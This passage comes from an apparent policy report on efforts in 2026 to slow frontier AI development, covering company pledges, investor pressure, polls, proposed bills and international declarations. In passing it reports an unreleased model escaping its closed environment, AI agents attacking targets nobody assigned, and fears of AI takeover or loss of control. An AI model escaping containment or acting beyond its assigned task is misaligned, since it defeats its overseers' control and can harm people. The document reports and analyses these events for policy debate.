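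The most important difference is how much a single defector can change the outcome. Warming depends on the sum of everyone's emissions. The United States produces 13 per cent of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, yet its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement adds only about 0.1 °C to the warming expected under national pledges, according to the *Emissions Gap Report 2025*. The other members' cuts are still worthwhile. With superintelligence, a single successful project could determine the outcome for everyone, and forty countries that had held back would only have delayed it.

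Exceeding a warming limit and later returning below it may also have no equivalent for superintelligence. UNEP can plan for warming to peak at 1.7 °C and then decline because much of the damage increases with each fraction of a degree, and people will still control the power stations. People who lost control of a superintelligence could not count on regaining it by the end of the century.

### Losing the power to choose before superintelligence

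Pueyo thinks that the point of no return could come well before superintelligence does. The argument is a thought experiment in which engineers have solved the technical problem of making machines pursue the goals they are given, and governments leave markets alone. Firms that keep more of their earnings grow faster and displace the others. What they keep is

earnings retained = production − wages − payments to owners − wear and tear − taxes.

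Competition therefore rewards firms that reduce what they pay in wages, dividends or taxes. Advertising and clever management get people to work more for less. Automated firms that pay no dividends outgrow those that do, until owners have no role either. Taxes shrink to what firms are willing to pay. The economy could eventually be enormous yet benefit nobody, even though every machine had followed its instructions.

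The point of no return comes from dependence. As computers spread into every part of life and firms get better at shaping what people want, governments find it harder to take back decisions they have left to markets. They may lose the ability to refuse a superintelligence years before one exists. This is like carbon lock-in, except that the locked-in technology increasingly makes the decisions itself.

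The thought experiment partly assumes its conclusion, because it removes the governments that now tax firms and set minimum wages. It is more convincing as a description of a pressure than as a forecast. Pueyo's remedy is far more ambitious than a treaty. It would replace the goal of economic growth with cooperation and sufficiency, because Pueyo thinks rules alone cannot hold back a mass of competing firms. The Montreal Protocol is evidence against this claim, since governments removed CFCs from a competitive market without changing the economic system. But industry could already see how to manage without CFCs, whereas Pueyo worries about a society that no longer knows how to manage without its machines.

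## How AI companies behave under market pressure

If competition constrains firms as much as Pueyo fears, AI companies should be unable to slow down even when their leaders want to. We can test this against the second half of 2026, when the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business, all said that development should go more slowly. The useful evidence is what they did next, especially whether any of it lost them money or put them behind competitors.

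### The money at stake

In 2025 Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital goods, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). By October their plans for 2026 totalled as much as $740 billion, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). These four and Oracle have committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Some of that is for leases of up to 30 years. A company that has signed such a lease must pay the rent whether or not its AI improves, so it has a strong reason to keep finding uses for the building.

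AI revenue is growing fast but is much smaller than the big four's capital spending. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026). Skilled forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. The comparison is rough, since the big four also use their data centres for other customers and products. But much of the spending will pay off only if AI revenue keeps multiplying, which probably requires better models.

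Public shareholders add to the pressure. SpaceX set a record in June by raising about $75 billion in its initial public offering. Anthropic broke it on 19 November by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, or $81.3 billion. When trading closed that day, the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

American companies also have Chinese competitors. In mid-November Alibaba launched a model that it said rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on 4 November. By December it was the leading open-weight model, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

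Investors can slow AI as well as speed it up. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent. Over October and November an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors worried about how companies would finance their spending and what it would earn. If lenders and shareholders demand better terms, companies can afford fewer chips, which can slow AI development without a treaty.

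So far the falls show only that this could happen. Two weeks after the November drop, investors gave Anthropic more money than any company had ever raised in a first share sale. Investors withdraw because they fear losing money, not because a technology is dangerous to the world, and a company that runs short of cash may cut safety research or rush out a product before it cuts anything else.

### The calls to slow down

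In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research could produce systems beyond anyone's understanding or control. According to the statement, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow down together. The signatories asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

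Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the statement. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody else knows it, and so on. Common knowledge could help rivals in an assurance game trust one another. But signing is easy, and rivals can't tell from a signature what a company will do when it is ahead and could lose its lead.

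In August, OpenAI paused its efforts to train frontier models (the most capable ones) and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped from the closed environment in which it was supposed to run (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist called for the whole industry to slow down. On the same day, the company reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*).

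In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked companies on 12 September to improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. He also cited the July break-in at Hugging Face, which had shown that a group of AI agents could attack targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. By 2026, he argued, there was plenty to study, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

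His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators much the same access as its own employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes cooperation difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

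ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes how Amodei ranked possible global agreements. He thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible, while testing models before release would be harder to agree on and a speed limit on self-improvement harder still.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" after one hour. Altman agreed an hour and a half later. That evening, Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

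Amodei also argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over China's, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. If the lead is eight months, for instance, American companies have time for eight months of extra testing in total. That would be less than the year or two he hoped to gain. Unless the lead is longer than recent Chinese models suggest, the second step can't provide that much time without the third.

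The American lead over China can change. Amodei wants the United States to keep its controls on exports to China, which could lengthen that lead. An American slowdown might also slow China, because Chinese companies train some of their models on the outputs of American ones. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that one American official thought this was the main reason they had narrowed the gap, while people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

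### Still no stop

By November the word "pacing" was popular, but Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what it meant in practice. The Information reported in *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* that Altman had briefed OpenAI's staff on three proposals the industry was discussing, and predicted that the companies would find it very hard to agree.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offered more detail, in the form of five principles for American legislation:

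1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law requires every frontier company to admit them.
4. **A speed limit.** For the first 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
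5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government can block models that reach certain levels of capability if safety and security have not improved to match.

Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he supports the first four principles but would pace the frontier by limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research. Officials can measure computing power, but the science of risk assessment is so immature that decisions to block a model would rest on contested judgement.

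Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) had similarly described humanity's passage to powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable". In Part 2 he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. None of these shows that a stop is infeasible. The first is a reason for democracies not to stop alone, and the other two are reasons not to want a stop at all. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible, but that promise covers only one company, and Anthropic would judge when the condition was met.

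Altman took a similar position a few hours later. He called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people, but also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

### What the companies did

Anthropic kept its promise to admit evaluators. In October it agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Within days of the first essay, Altman said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, without waiting for a law.

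OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public in 2026. Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. The delay probably cost OpenAI money, given what SpaceX and Anthropic raised. Altman acknowledged that the shift towards safety would cost something, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). But postponing a share sale does not slow research, and OpenAI can still raise money from private investors.

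AI companies have weakened their formal safety commitments. In its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors did not, according to TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told the magazine that promises by one company made little sense if its competitors were racing ahead.

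Such changes fit the assurance game, since each company in effect says it will be careful if the others are. They are arguably more honest than a promise that nobody would keep. But if every company may relax its rules when a rival does, the least careful company can set the standard for all.

Model releases did not visibly slow after September either. Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was available for outside testing by mid-November. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the companies may have started training these models before Amodei's first essay, and a promise made in September might not affect releases until the following year.

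Anthropic's clearest departure from business as usual came with the second essay. It postponed pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models. It was moving more than 100 technical staff from teams that make its models more capable to safety and security work, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

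Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on news of the delay, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One morning's trading is poor evidence that investors reward caution, though they evidently did not punish this delay. The shares had fallen below $83 during the previous week and, judging by the figures in The Straits Times, had recovered to about $91.50 before the announcement, so a 7 per cent move was not unusual. The delay also did not affect the models Anthropic was already selling, Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

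Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei calls this wait an experiment and may lengthen it. He recommends that the whole industry wait four to six times as long. The difference is a rough measure of how much competition constrains even a company whose leader wants to slow down.

Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days for every improved model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Waits of 14 days would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. All of these are middle estimates from very wide ranges.

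Häggström (2026) made a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If Anthropic loses control after six more model generations, and nobody makes progress during the waits, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Lifland's figure is lower partly because it accounts for research continuing during the waits. Häggström deliberately made generous assumptions and still found the offer hopelessly inadequate.

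The best-documented case of an AI company sacrificing capability comes from China. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Because the weights are public, others could train the model on the missing material. The case shows that a company in a tight race will give up some of a dangerous skill, but Moonshot did not slow its overall progress.

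### The critics and the companies' answers

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argued that a slowdown would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that suit it. A large AI company might welcome compulsory audits that cost $50 million a year, for example, because it can afford them and a new competitor can't.

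Anthropic has partly met this challenge, since no law required its evaluators, its delay or its waiting period. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than Congress, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. A company seeking protection would be unlikely to ask for either, although Anthropic did circulate a draft bill in Congress that would have overridden some state laws. It later promised to rewrite the bill. A proposal that serves Anthropic's interests can still make AI safer.

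Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks companies should not set the pace. Karpf observes that Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but not enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that those supervisors have influence only because governments require them and can impose heavy fines.

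Pay is another problem. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who earned a fifth of that for similar work would soon apply for a job there, and one who earned the same would depend on funders with a stake in the company. Karpf compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001.

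Karpf is less fair in claiming that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. The September essay called on governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, and Part 2 would let the government block a model. Until Congress passes such a law, though, Anthropic can send its evaluators away, so the objection holds for now. METR did report in November that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, which many safety campaigners would consider alarming. Publishing this is some evidence of METR's independence, but investors may have taken the finding as good news.

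Mowshowitz challenges Anthropic's reason for existing. Amodei calls the company's strategy a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company leads others to copy its precautions. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators looks like an example of this.

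But Amodei concedes that being in the lead speeds up the whole field, and that the strategy works best for the leading company, though he says it also works to some extent for one that is behind. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic could encourage precautions from second place, and that racing for the lead makes its rivals race harder too. The net effect depends on how fast the others would have gone without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* mostly supports Mowshowitz, since adding a team to the race usually raises the chance of disaster, but it doesn't include a team whose precautions the others imitate.

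Häggström goes further and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei answers that abstaining would deprive people of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian states. If Anthropic is two months ahead of its nearest rival, stopping would directly delay the most capable AI by about two months. The delay would be longer only if rivals relaxed, became alarmed or followed its example. Three rivals followed Amodei's words within nine hours in September, but each only had to post on social media to do so.

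## What the public wants and what governments have done

Amodei and Altman both want governments to help set the pace, so that no company has to slow down alone. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, but by the end of October 2026 Congress had passed no law to regulate it.

### What people tell pollsters

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, asked 2,140 American adults about the speed of AI development between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 per cent called the speed too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

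The share of people who answer "too fast" does not seem to depend much on which other answers a poll offers. Pew Research Center asked a similar question in February and also let people say they were not sure, as *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports. Sixteen per cent were not sure, and "about the right pace" fell to 19 per cent and "too slowly" to 2, but 63 per cent still chose "too quickly". The share has probably risen since 2023, when 49 per cent of respondents in a poll described in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* called AI development too fast and 19 per cent were uncertain.

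However, Democrats and Republicans may be moving apart on this issue. In a YouGov (2026) poll from around the end of May, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, after President Donald Trump had publicly opposed a slowdown, AP-NORC's figures were 76 and 54 per cent (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The two pollsters asked different questions, so the gap may have widened less than it seems. If it has widened, views on AI could come to depend heavily on party, as views on climate policy already do in the United States.

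Support for stopping AI depends heavily on what other options a poll offers. In the summer of 2025, Verasight asked 1,509 adults whether they favoured, opposed or were not sure about a temporary pause on systems that can outperform people at most tasks, to last until stronger regulations were in place, and 67 per cent favoured it (*A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 2025). In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Only 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47 per cent chose to slow down (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A CBS News poll from the same month, *Will AI harm humans?*, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

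Many people who accept a pause when it is the only option offered would therefore prefer something milder. Safety standards are more popular than either. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported requiring companies to meet independent standards even if that slowed development. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), in which the AI Policy Institute argues for such rules, found that voters preferred mandatory standards to every alternative they were offered.

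Few polls have covered superintelligence itself. The most detailed is a survey of 2,000 adults that the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette ran for the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025. Respondents first read a description, given in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), that defined "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, and mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64 per cent then said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible.

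The 64 per cent combines the 30 per cent or so of all respondents who said "never" with the 34 per cent or so who would accept superintelligence once somebody had shown that it was safe. A year later, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", and 58 per cent were opposed, as Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. Campaigners can fairly cite either majority as evidence of support for a ban that governments could lift, but the 30 per cent figure is a better measure of support for a permanent ban.

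The 2025 poll also covered whether people expected superintelligence to be developed. About 67 per cent expected somebody to develop it, 23 per cent expected something to prevent it, and the rest were not sure. Fewer than 23 per cent were counting on governments to step in, because that figure includes people who thought the technology would fall short. The poll did not directly ask whether superintelligence could be stopped, and some of those who expected it may have thought it could be.

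Respondents who knew most about what AI could already do were the most likely to expect superhuman AI, at 77 per cent, and they also supported strong regulation more than others did. Among those who knew least, only 54 per cent expected it, and 39 per cent supported unrestricted AI development. This is only a correlation, but the pattern would be reversed if expecting superintelligence mainly made people give up.

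### Why opinion has changed so little

People hold these views without knowing much about the subject. In the summer of 2026 researchers asked 5,154 adults to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48 per cent, slightly below the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Daily users of AI scored 49 per cent, although 82 per cent of them said they understood the basics. Opinions based on so little knowledge could shift quickly after an accident or an advertising campaign.

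The opinions people give in a poll may also be very different from what decides their vote. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. They did not have to choose between the two, or between AI and the price of food. When a poll described by Balara (2025) in *Fox News Poll* did ask voters to choose, eight in ten preferred careful development to rapid advances that would keep the country ahead of rivals like China, though careful development is easier to prefer while the country is ahead.

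Even voters whose main concern is AI have had trouble finding a party to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent of adults said the Democrats would handle AI better, 21 per cent said the Republicans and 39 per cent said neither. Politicians who ignore the issue therefore lose few votes to the other party.

### From open letters to the courts

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 33,700 people signed. The letter may have made the danger easier to discuss, but no leading laboratory stopped and no government imposed a moratorium. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside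 pandemics and nuclear war, but it didn't ask them to do anything specific.

The Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 went further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories were an unusual mixture. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists Prince Harry, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) adds the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

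Such a broad coalition is hard to dismiss as partisan. But its members can agree on a short statement partly because it doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition, how anyone would recognise a superintelligence before it existed, or how many scientists would count as a consensus.

Opposition to data centres is less ambitious, and people can act on it more directly because local officials usually have to approve the buildings. Of 1,397 adults polled in March 2026, 65 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their own community, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*. Their reasons were mostly practical, with 72 per cent citing electricity costs and 64 per cent water use.

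Support for data centres also depends on how the question is worded. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 per cent of people supported a new data centre in their area and 28 per cent opposed one. Support fell to 23 per cent if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 per cent if it would add $50.

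If residents object that a data centre will raise their electricity bills, the company can pay for its own power station or build in the next county. Local protest is therefore unlikely to stop superintelligence, and most of the protesters are not trying to. It could still delay the growth in computing power if it became so common that companies had no easier county to move to. In November, Reuters reported that investors were worried that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections might slow construction.

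On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

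A court order would bind the companies without a vote in Congress, but one is unlikely. Private plaintiffs who sue under California's main unfair competition law must show that they have already lost money or property, which is difficult when the catastrophe they fear has not happened. Judges may also think that legislators should make a decision this large. California's own suit against OpenAI, filed four days later, is about the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Courts are more used to judging harm that has already happened, but a company that loses such a case usually pays and continues operating.

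### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It is the closest proposal in Congress to what the Statement on Superintelligence called for, though it is stricter in that the ban would be permanent.

According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill defines a superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". Less powerful but still advanced systems would face a pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Penalties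 would go up to 20 years in prison in some cases.

The prison terms matter because a company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. A company that expects to earn hundreds of billions of dollars might risk a fine of one billion, but its engineers and directors would think harder about risking twenty years in prison. The argument that someone will go ahead because someone would gain leaves out this sort of penalty.

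The definition is hard to apply because nobody can safely test whether a system is able to destroy humanity. The bill therefore also bans systems with what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This is sensible in principle because it draws a line well short of the danger, and Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that people cooperate far better when they know where the line is.

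But some AI systems may already cross this line. The 2025 Bryson Gillette survey listed deceiving people as something AI could already do, and marked respondents wrong if they disagreed. If the ban is read literally, it could cover products that millions of people use at work. A looser reading would leave officials to decide how much deception is too much, and to argue the point with the richest companies in the world.

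The other difficulty is that an American law binds only Americans. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department towards agreements to ban superintelligence, and Sanders urged Trump to negotiate one with President Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week. An American ban could help persuade China that the United States would hold back if the two countries are in an assurance game, but it would give China the lead if they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

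Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi, praised Sanders and Casar but would not endorse the ban, and called for "a more measured approach".

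The bill had little chance in the Congress that received it, where the controlling Republicans had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. The midterms may improve its chances from January 2027, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsors regard the ban as a priority for anyone seeking the 2028 Democratic presidential nomination.

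### Anthropic's draft

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let a company release an advanced model unless the government persuaded a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas the Sanders–Casar bill would require government approval before release. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, and it would not require the organisations that evaluate models to have a licence. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

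The most important difference between the Sanders–Casar bill and Anthropic's draft is who bears the burden of proof. Researchers are often unsure how dangerous a new model is, and when they are, whichever side has to prove its case will usually lose. If experts put the risk from a model at between 0.1 and 10 per cent, the company could hardly show that it was safe, so the Sanders–Casar bill would probably keep it off the market. Anthropic's draft would probably let it through, because the government could hardly show that catastrophe was imminent.

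Amodei's second essay came six weeks after the leak and went further than the draft on both testing and blocking models. Members of Congress should wait for the rewritten text to see what Anthropic will support.

### Trump's position

On 14 September Trump called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Eight days later he told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He also said he would use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, because "artificial" makes it sound fake. His promises about superintelligence could therefore refer to any AI, including chatbots.

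His tone softened during the autumn. At the end of September he held a summit with the leaders of the main AI companies. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, then said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

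Trump used to deny the danger. He now accepts that somebody should manage it, but not that anyone should be forced to. Polls may have contributed to the change, since 67 per cent of adults in the AP-NORC survey disapproved of how he was handling AI. He has believed throughout that the winner takes everything, and in the game-theory models this belief is what makes a race so hard to stop.

### Laws and declarations elsewhere

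Existing binding rules mostly require companies to be careful and to report what they do. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, or face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. A company that complies may still train a model ten times as large. California requires developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and disclose serious incidents. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a law that calls for independent oversight.

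China may be next. On 3 November its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). It is still unclear what the law will forbid. That month Qiushi, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay warning that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

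American officials who say that China would never slow down should take the essay seriously. Whether two rivals can slow down together depends on how dangerous each thinks the technology is, and an essay in Qiushi, a party journal, is a better guide to the party's thinking than a professor's conference speech. But it is only an essay, possibly intended partly for foreign readers, and Chinese companies kept releasing stronger models that month. The two governments also seem to have started from different views of the danger. The essay warned about human survival roughly two months after an American president had called such fears a hoax.

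Other governments have mainly issued declarations:

- **The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.** On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that it has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.
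- **The United Nations appeal.** On 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He can set a deadline, but he has no way to enforce it.
- **The Manchester Compact.** On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham indicated this should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September.

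The compact could be the most useful of these, because the United States and China both belong to the G20. It is also the least certain, since it doesn't exist yet and Trump has spoken against robust regulation. A government that puts international agreement first can also look active without regulating its own companies.

Declarations sometimes lead to binding law. The first treaty to protect the ozone layer, signed in Vienna in 1985, set no limits on CFCs, but the Montreal Protocol did so two years later. The climate convention of 1992 had no binding limits either, and more than thirty years later emissions are still close to their peak. At the end of 2026 it is too early to know whether the Paris Call will turn out more like the ozone treaty or the climate convention, though the absence of the two leading AI powers is a bad sign.

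### The cost of waiting

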